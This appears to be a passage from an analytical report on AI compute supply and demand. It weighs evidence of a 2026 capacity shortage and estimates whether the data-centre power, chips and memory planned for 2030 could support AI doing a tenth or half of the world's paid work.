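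In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, argues that AI's efficiency is now improving about fourfold a year and that many proposed data centres will never open. He warns against repeating an earlier mistake. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Many officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed.

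The Texas queue supports Lovins's point about proposals, but his argument about efficiency is weaker so far. Google's token use grew about eighteenfold a year between 2024 and 2026. If each token represented the same work, Google's computing needs would still have grown about 4.5-fold a year even with a fourfold annual improvement in efficiency. The true figure is lower because some tokens were cached. Lovins also put AI at 11% of data-centre electricity in 2025, compared with the 14–25% estimated earlier.

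His main concern is power plants and grid equipment, which last for decades and which other customers may have to pay for. That risk can exist even during a chip shortage, because a power plant built for a cancelled campus could stand idle while every data centre in the next county was full.

### The balance of evidence in December 2026

There is strong evidence that capacity was fully used from about February to October 2026. Rents for old chips rose, customers could not rent H100s by the hour, Anthropic rationed its service, and Microsoft's sales grew when new capacity opened. These signs come from different companies and have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be misleading.

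By early December, large, well-connected clusters were probably still scarce, while small clusters and short contracts were easier to find. Dylan Patel and Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that demand still exceeded supply, and that companies renting out chips could succeed without providing particularly good service. That fits a seller's market, but SemiAnalysis's own data on falling rents suggests that buyers were gaining bargaining power.

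If rents for large clusters kept falling, or Azure's growth slowed after new capacity opened, that would be much stronger evidence of a surplus than the November cuts. If rents instead recovered once SpaceX had filled its short leases, the November cuts would look like a brief adjustment.

### Why neither a shortage nor a glut settles the question for 2030

A company's shortage of AI capacity today is weak evidence that it has planned too little for later years. Anthropic was short in May because capacity it had already arranged had not arrived yet. When it leased Colossus 1, it already had agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom for up to 10 GW in total. Amazon would deliver nearly 1 GW of this by the end of 2026, and the Google capacity would start to open in 2027. The lease provided about 0.3 GW, less than 1% of the AI capacity now running, and that was enough for Anthropic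 to double some limits.

A shortage also reflects demand for what AI can do now, at today's prices. Even if customers wanted twice today's capacity, that would be about 88 GW, roughly half of the 180 GW in the middle case for 2030.

A glut could disappear just as quickly. If a fifth of the world's AI capacity were idle and demand doubled every year, customers would be using all of it in about four months, even if developers' plans for 2030 hadn't changed. Demand could grow faster if a new model could do work that earlier ones could not. Much of the fibre-optic cable left unused after the dotcom crash, which Strategy& cites as a warning about overbuilding, later carried the internet's growth. A surplus in 2027 would be a serious problem for the companies that had borrowed to build it, but a shortage could still follow.

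## Would the planned capacity be enough for a rapid deployment?

The AI capacity that companies will probably have by the end of 2030 would be enough to do a tenth of the world's paid work if matching one worker still takes about 120 watts. AI could do half of the world's work only if it used about a third as much electricity per task as it does now. Automating research first would need only a small part of that capacity. But if the work were harder, so that an average workday took ten times as many tokens, and efficiency did not improve, doing a tenth of the world's work would need more than five times the power likely to be available.

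### From total capacity to power for work

The low, middle and high figures for 2030 are 110, 180 and 260 GW of facility power. Training and research will use part of that. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts 93.3 GW for AI inference and 62.2 GW for AI training in 2030, so inference would use 60% of AI capacity, up from 48% in 2025. Most of the other 40% would go to experiments.

Chips also stand idle at night and during repairs. A load factor of 70% is the middle of the 60–80% range for AI sites, so:

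average power for inference = facility power × 0.6 × 0.7

| Capacity case for 2030 | Facility power | Share for inference | Average power for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 110 GW | 66 GW | 46 GW |
| Middle | 180 GW | 108 GW | 76 GW |
| High | 260 GW | 156 GW | 109 GW |

Load factors are easy to apply in the wrong direction. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lowers projected power needs for 2030 from 80 GW to about 50 GW because chips are busy only about 60% of the time. That adjustment makes sense for a fixed number of chips, which use less electricity when idle. But companies need more chips to do a fixed amount of work if those chips are idle part of the time. At a load factor of 60%, the middle case would provide 65 GW for inference instead of 76 GW.

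The load factor makes the test slightly too strict at 0.12 GW per million worker-equivalents, because that estimate already includes some idle time.

### Comparing supply with the three deployment cases

The table below gives the average power each deployment case would need. "Enough" means that even the low capacity case would cover the work, "lagging" means that even the high capacity case would not, and "unclear" means that the answer depends on how much capacity companies build.

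| Assumption | 10 million | 350 million | 1.75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting from 0.12 GW per million** | 1.2 GW, enough | 42 GW, enough | 210 GW, lagging |
| 3 times the efficiency | 0.4 GW, enough | 14 GW, enough | 70 GW, unclear |
| 10 times the efficiency | 0.1 GW, enough | 4 GW, enough | 21 GW, enough |
| 10 times the tokens | 12 GW, enough | 420 GW, lagging | 2,100 GW, lagging |
| 10 times the tokens, 3 times the efficiency | 4 GW, enough | 140 GW, lagging | 700 GW, lagging |
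| **Starting from 0.58 GW per million** | 5.8 GW, enough | 203 GW, lagging | 1,015 GW, lagging |
| 3 times the efficiency | 1.9 GW, enough | 68 GW, unclear | 338 GW, lagging |
| 10 times the efficiency | 0.6 GW, enough | 20 GW, enough | 102 GW, unclear |
| 10 times the tokens | 58 GW, unclear | 2,030 GW, lagging | 10,150 GW, lagging |
| 10 times the tokens, 3 times the efficiency | 19 GW, enough | 677 GW, lagging | 3,383 GW, lagging |

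If tokens per task and efficiency both rose tenfold, they would cancel out and each column would return to its starting value.

Of the deployments that planned capacity appears to cover, the least certain is 350 million worker-equivalents, which would need 42 GW. The middle case would leave 34 GW spare, but the low case would leave only 4 GW, which ordinary uses such as chatbots and advertising could easily use up. Planned capacity could therefore probably support a tenth of the world's work, but not if investment falls sharply.

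The 10 million case passes almost every test, although the table leaves out the computing that automated researchers need for experiments. On Dean's figures, including it would raise the total to about 8–12 GW, and most of the increase would come from capacity already set aside for research. Even 12 GW is about a quarter of the AI capacity running today.

Data centres alone could not supply the 1.75 billion worker-equivalents in the largest case. *Compute as People* estimates that the world has roughly 1 billion knowledge workers, so this case would have to include a lot of physical work. Robots doing that work would need their own electricity, which these figures leave out. Matching just the 1 billion knowledge workers would take 120 GW at 0.12 GW per million workers, slightly more than the high case would provide.

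### Break-even efficiency

The break-even gain is the improvement in work per unit of electricity at which supply would just cover a deployment case:

break-even gain = power required at today's efficiency ÷ average power for inference

The last column spreads the gain needed in the middle case over the four years to the end of 2030.

| Deployment case | Low capacity | Middle capacity | High capacity | Yearly gain, middle capacity |
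|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million at 0.12 GW | None | None | None | None |
| 1.75 billion at 0.12 GW | 4.5 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 350 million at 0.58 GW | 4.4 times | 2.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 350 million at 0.12 GW, 10 times the tokens | 9 times | 5.6 times | 3.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.75 billion at 0.58 GW | 22 times | 13 times | 9 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.75 billion at 0.12 GW, 10 times the tokens | 45 times | 28 times | 19 times | 2.3 times |

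The 10 million case needs no gain unless it starts from 0.58 GW and uses ten times the tokens. Even then, a gain of 1.3 times would be enough with the low capacity.

For half of the world's work at 0.12 GW, the required rate of improvement is almost exactly the historical rate for chips, so the outcome depends heavily on whether that rate continues. Kim and colleagues modelled a fast path, on which data-centre performance doubles about every 2.34 years, and a slow one, on which it rises about 2.8-fold in a decade. On the fast path, performance would rise 3.3-fold in four years, more than the 2.8-fold needed. The slow path would not reach 2.8-fold until about 2036.

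Old chips would lower the fleet's average efficiency. Suppose that companies keep all 44 GW now running and add 34 GW a year, and that each year's new chips are 1.3 times as efficient as the previous year's. By the end of 2030, the whole fleet would be only about 1.8 times as efficient as today's. But the estimate of 0.12 GW assumed H100s, and Nvidia's newer GB200s provide about 1.75 times as much computing per megawatt, so part of the required gain has already happened.

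More recent evidence suggests much faster progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The power of AI data centres roughly doubled over a similar period, so each gigawatt could run about 2.3 times as many agents. At that rate, the 2.8-fold gain would take about 15 months and the 13-fold gain just over three years.

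However, one good year is a weak basis for a four-year forecast. Epoch AI's index accounts for memory and the links between chips, which matter more for agents than raw calculation. Manufacturers have recently improved both, but they may not be able to repeat those gains every year. The IEA also warns that new capabilities can open up "far more energy-intensive use cases", and the rows with ten times the tokens represent that risk.

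Optimistic forecasts depend heavily on efficiency. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* predicts that the world could run 1.4 billion digital employees in 2030, up from 6.8 million in early 2026. It projects ten times as many chips and a 14-fold gain in model efficiency. Multiplying 6.8 million by both factors gives about 950 million, so the forecast must include some further improvement. With the extra chips alone, the total would be 68 million.

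### How fast would developers have to build?

The answer for 2030 matters less if the necessary AI arrives earlier or later. The table shows how much capacity companies would have to add each year on average, starting from 44 GW at the end of 2026, if the AI arrives at the end of 2027, 2029 or 2031 and firms then take two years to put it to work. The total facility power needed is the power required divided by 0.42, which combines the inference share and the load factor. Figures in brackets assume that the whole fleet becomes 1.3 times as efficient each year.

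| Deployment case | Facility power at today's efficiency | AI arrives in 2027 | AI arrives in 2029 | AI arrives in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million at 0.12 GW | 100 GW | 19 GW a year (under 1) | 11 GW a year (0) | 8 GW a year (0) |
| 350 million at 0.58 GW | 483 GW | 146 GW a year (59) | 88 GW a year (17) | 63 GW a year (5) |
| 1.75 billion at 0.12 GW | 500 GW | 152 GW a year (61) | 91 GW a year (18) | 65 GW a year (5) |
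| 1.75 billion at 0.58 GW | 2,417 GW | 791 GW a year (352) | 475 GW a year (121) | 339 GW a year (49) |

The 10 million case is missing because it would need at most 14 GW, which companies already have.

The industry is adding 22–28 GW in 2026, a record for a single year, and may add 30–50 GW in 2027. For AI to do a tenth of the world's work at 0.12 GW, the industry could therefore add capacity more slowly than it does now. Reaching half of the world's work by the end of 2029 would require five to seven times the record pace, or two to three times if chips improve.

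If the AI arrived in 2029 instead, developers would need to add 18 GW a year rather than 61 GW, assuming chips keep improving. They would have two more years to build, and better chips would get more computation from each gigawatt by the deadline. The arrival date affects the result about as much as the size of the deployment does.

If firms could use the AI as soon as it arrived in 2027, even the 350 million case would need 100 GW by the end of that year, whereas companies will probably have 74–94 GW. A modest improvement in efficiency would close the gap.

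### AI that doesn't work like a person

Multiplying the number of workers by the watts per worker treats AI as identical employees, but AI's speed varies widely between tasks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that an AI employee can produce 10–100 times as much code or written analysis as a person working without AI. With ordinary desktop software, it is no faster than a person and often slower. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time, about the same as people. Related research found that agents take 1.4–2.7 times as many steps, and that later steps in a task can take three times as long as early ones.

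Some forecasts describe systems even less like people. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Measuring output avoids much of this problem, but the average power per worker-equivalent still depends on the mix of work, and the hardest tasks can account for most of the power. Suppose that half of the 350 million worker-equivalents write code and documents at a tenth of the usual 0.12 GW per million, while the other half operate awkward software at three times the usual figure. The first half would need 2 GW and the second 63 GW. The total of 65 GW is over 50% more than the original 42 GW.

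For many jobs, nobody can yet measure how much electricity AI would need per accepted result, because AI cannot yet do the work acceptably. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An estimate based on tasks that AI already does well may therefore be far too low.

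### Prices would move chips to valuable work

The 60% share for inference comes from a forecast that assumes ordinary growth. If AI could do most office jobs, employers would bid for chips that developers now use for experiments and other companies use to recommend videos.

Companies deploying transformative AI could afford to bid a lot for data-centre capacity. At 0.12 GW per million worker-equivalents and a load factor of 70%, 1 GW of capacity could do the work of 5.8 million people. Renting it costs $10–13 billion a year, or about $1,700–2,200 per worker-equivalent. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that the world's billion knowledge workers are paid $50–70 trillion a year, an average of $50,000–70,000 each. Even at 0.58 GW per million worker-equivalents, the rent would be about $8,000–11,000 each.

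If every AI chip in the world switched to paid work, the low, middle and high cases would provide 77, 126 and 182 GW on average. That would settle some of the unclear results. For example, if efficiency tripled, half of the world's work at 0.12 GW would need 70 GW, which the low case could then cover. But without efficiency gains, even the high case would be too small for half of the world's work at 0.12 GW (210 GW) or a tenth of it at 0.58 GW (203 GW).

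A complete switch is also unlikely. Developers need to run experiments to keep up with competitors, and Meta's advertising business depends on its recommender systems. If existing uses kept half of all inference capacity, the middle case would leave 38 GW for new work, slightly less than the 42 GW needed for a tenth of the world's work. How owners divide their chips therefore matters as much as the difference between the low and middle capacity cases.

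In a lasting shortage, high prices would also lead employers to automate well-paid work first and leave much of the lower-paid work to people. The shortage could therefore slow AI's spread across the workforce but have less effect on the value of what AI produced.

### Adoption may be slower than construction

Firms may take so long to reorganise around AI that data centres are ready well before most of the demand appears. If AI able to do half of the world's work arrived in 2027 and firms took five years to adopt it, instead of the two assumed above, companies would have to add 76 GW of data-centre capacity a year at today's efficiency instead of 152 GW. If chips also became 1.3 times as efficient each year, companies would need to add only 10 GW a year, less than half of what they are adding now.

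This is a good reason to doubt that a rapid deployment will happen, but it doesn't change how much power such a deployment would need. Slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay the 10 million case, since a laboratory can use its own chips. In the other two cases, slow adoption could also reduce supply, because developers would cut their plans if revenue were lower than they expected.

### Success would attract money and might speed up construction

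AI that could replace workers would be so profitable that companies would try to build far more capacity than they plan today. On the assumptions above, doing half of the world's work at 0.12 GW would require another 456 GW. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical 1 GW site at $38 billion, so the total would be about $17 trillion, or only about a third of a year's pay for the world's knowledge workers.

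The $17 trillion would be hard to spend quickly enough. Over three years, it comes to $5.8 trillion a year, about six times what the industry spends now and roughly 5–6% of the world's output. According to Epoch AI, once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if the industry's capital spending more than doubled annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up economic growth. The money for the largest buildout would therefore come partly from automation that the first chips had made possible.

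Expanding quickly would also make each additional chip or factory more expensive, an effect that *GATE* includes. A data centre also takes 18–24 months to build from its foundations, so nearly all those that opened within two years of a breakthrough would be projects that developers had already started or were about to start. Extra money would have much more effect on capacity three to five years later, by which time manufacturers could have built new factories.

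AI might shorten those times. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* cites Nvidia software that made one step of chip design 60 times as fast, and predicts that AI will cut the time between chip generations from two or three years to 12–18 months. It also describes a scenario in which AI speeds up permits and directs robots to build off-grid power plants in months. But it lists construction time among the limits that AI cannot overcome, and says that power plants take 2–10 years to build.

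The second view is more convincing for the next few years. Making one design step 60 times as fast saves little time if the other steps take as long as before. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to the IEA, renewable power plants take one to five years to build and transmission works can take three to five times as long. AI could prepare the applications and plan the routes, but landowners and regulators would still have to agree, and people would have to put up the towers. Capable robots could do that work, but companies would have to manufacture them first.

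### When chips or memory run short before power

Gigawatts would be the wrong measure of capacity if companies had too few chips to fill their powered data centres. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* argues that a chip shortage is the more likely problem. It estimates how many digital employees the world could support if half of each important resource went to them.

| Resource | Digital employees supported by half of the supply |
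|---|---|
| Advanced chip packaging | 75 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | 150 million |
| Advanced processor wafers | 450 million |
| Electricity | 2.6 billion |

The order is plausible, but the electricity row is misleading. Half of the world's electricity is about 1,700 GW, and almost none of it reaches sites with data centres. The practical limit is the number of sites with a building, a substation and a working grid connection or power plant.

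World electricity production is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects world demand to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year, reaching 33,600 TWh in 2030. Doing half of the world's work at 0.12 GW would use about 1,840 TWh a year, which is less than two years of that growth. But at 0.58 GW it would use about 8,900 TWh a year, or 26% of the world demand expected in 2030, and generation would become a serious limit.

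Packaging and memory are harder to obtain. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, according to Epoch AI. AI companies can therefore get little extra supply by outbidding makers of other products, and most growth has to come from new factories.

Memory shipments also give a separate estimate of how much work AI could do. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on frontier models. An agent can work 8,760 hours a year, over four times as long as a person who works 2,000. If an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a person's, and the same deductions for research and idle time apply, those agents could do the work of about 61–315 million people.

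The power available at the end of 2027 gives a result very similar to the estimate based on memory. With 74–94 GW of facility power, AI could do the work of 259–329 million people at 0.12 GW per million, or 54–68 million at 0.58 GW per million. The close match is partly luck, since both ranges are wide and nobody knows how much an hour of an agent's work is worth. But it suggests that memory would not limit AI work much more than power would by then.

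Epoch AI adds that the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models. If such models became good enough for most jobs, both limits would ease. But a chip that did twice as many calculations per watt with the same memory might run few more agents. The break-even gains above would then overstate how much more work companies could get from their data centres, because they count only electricity.
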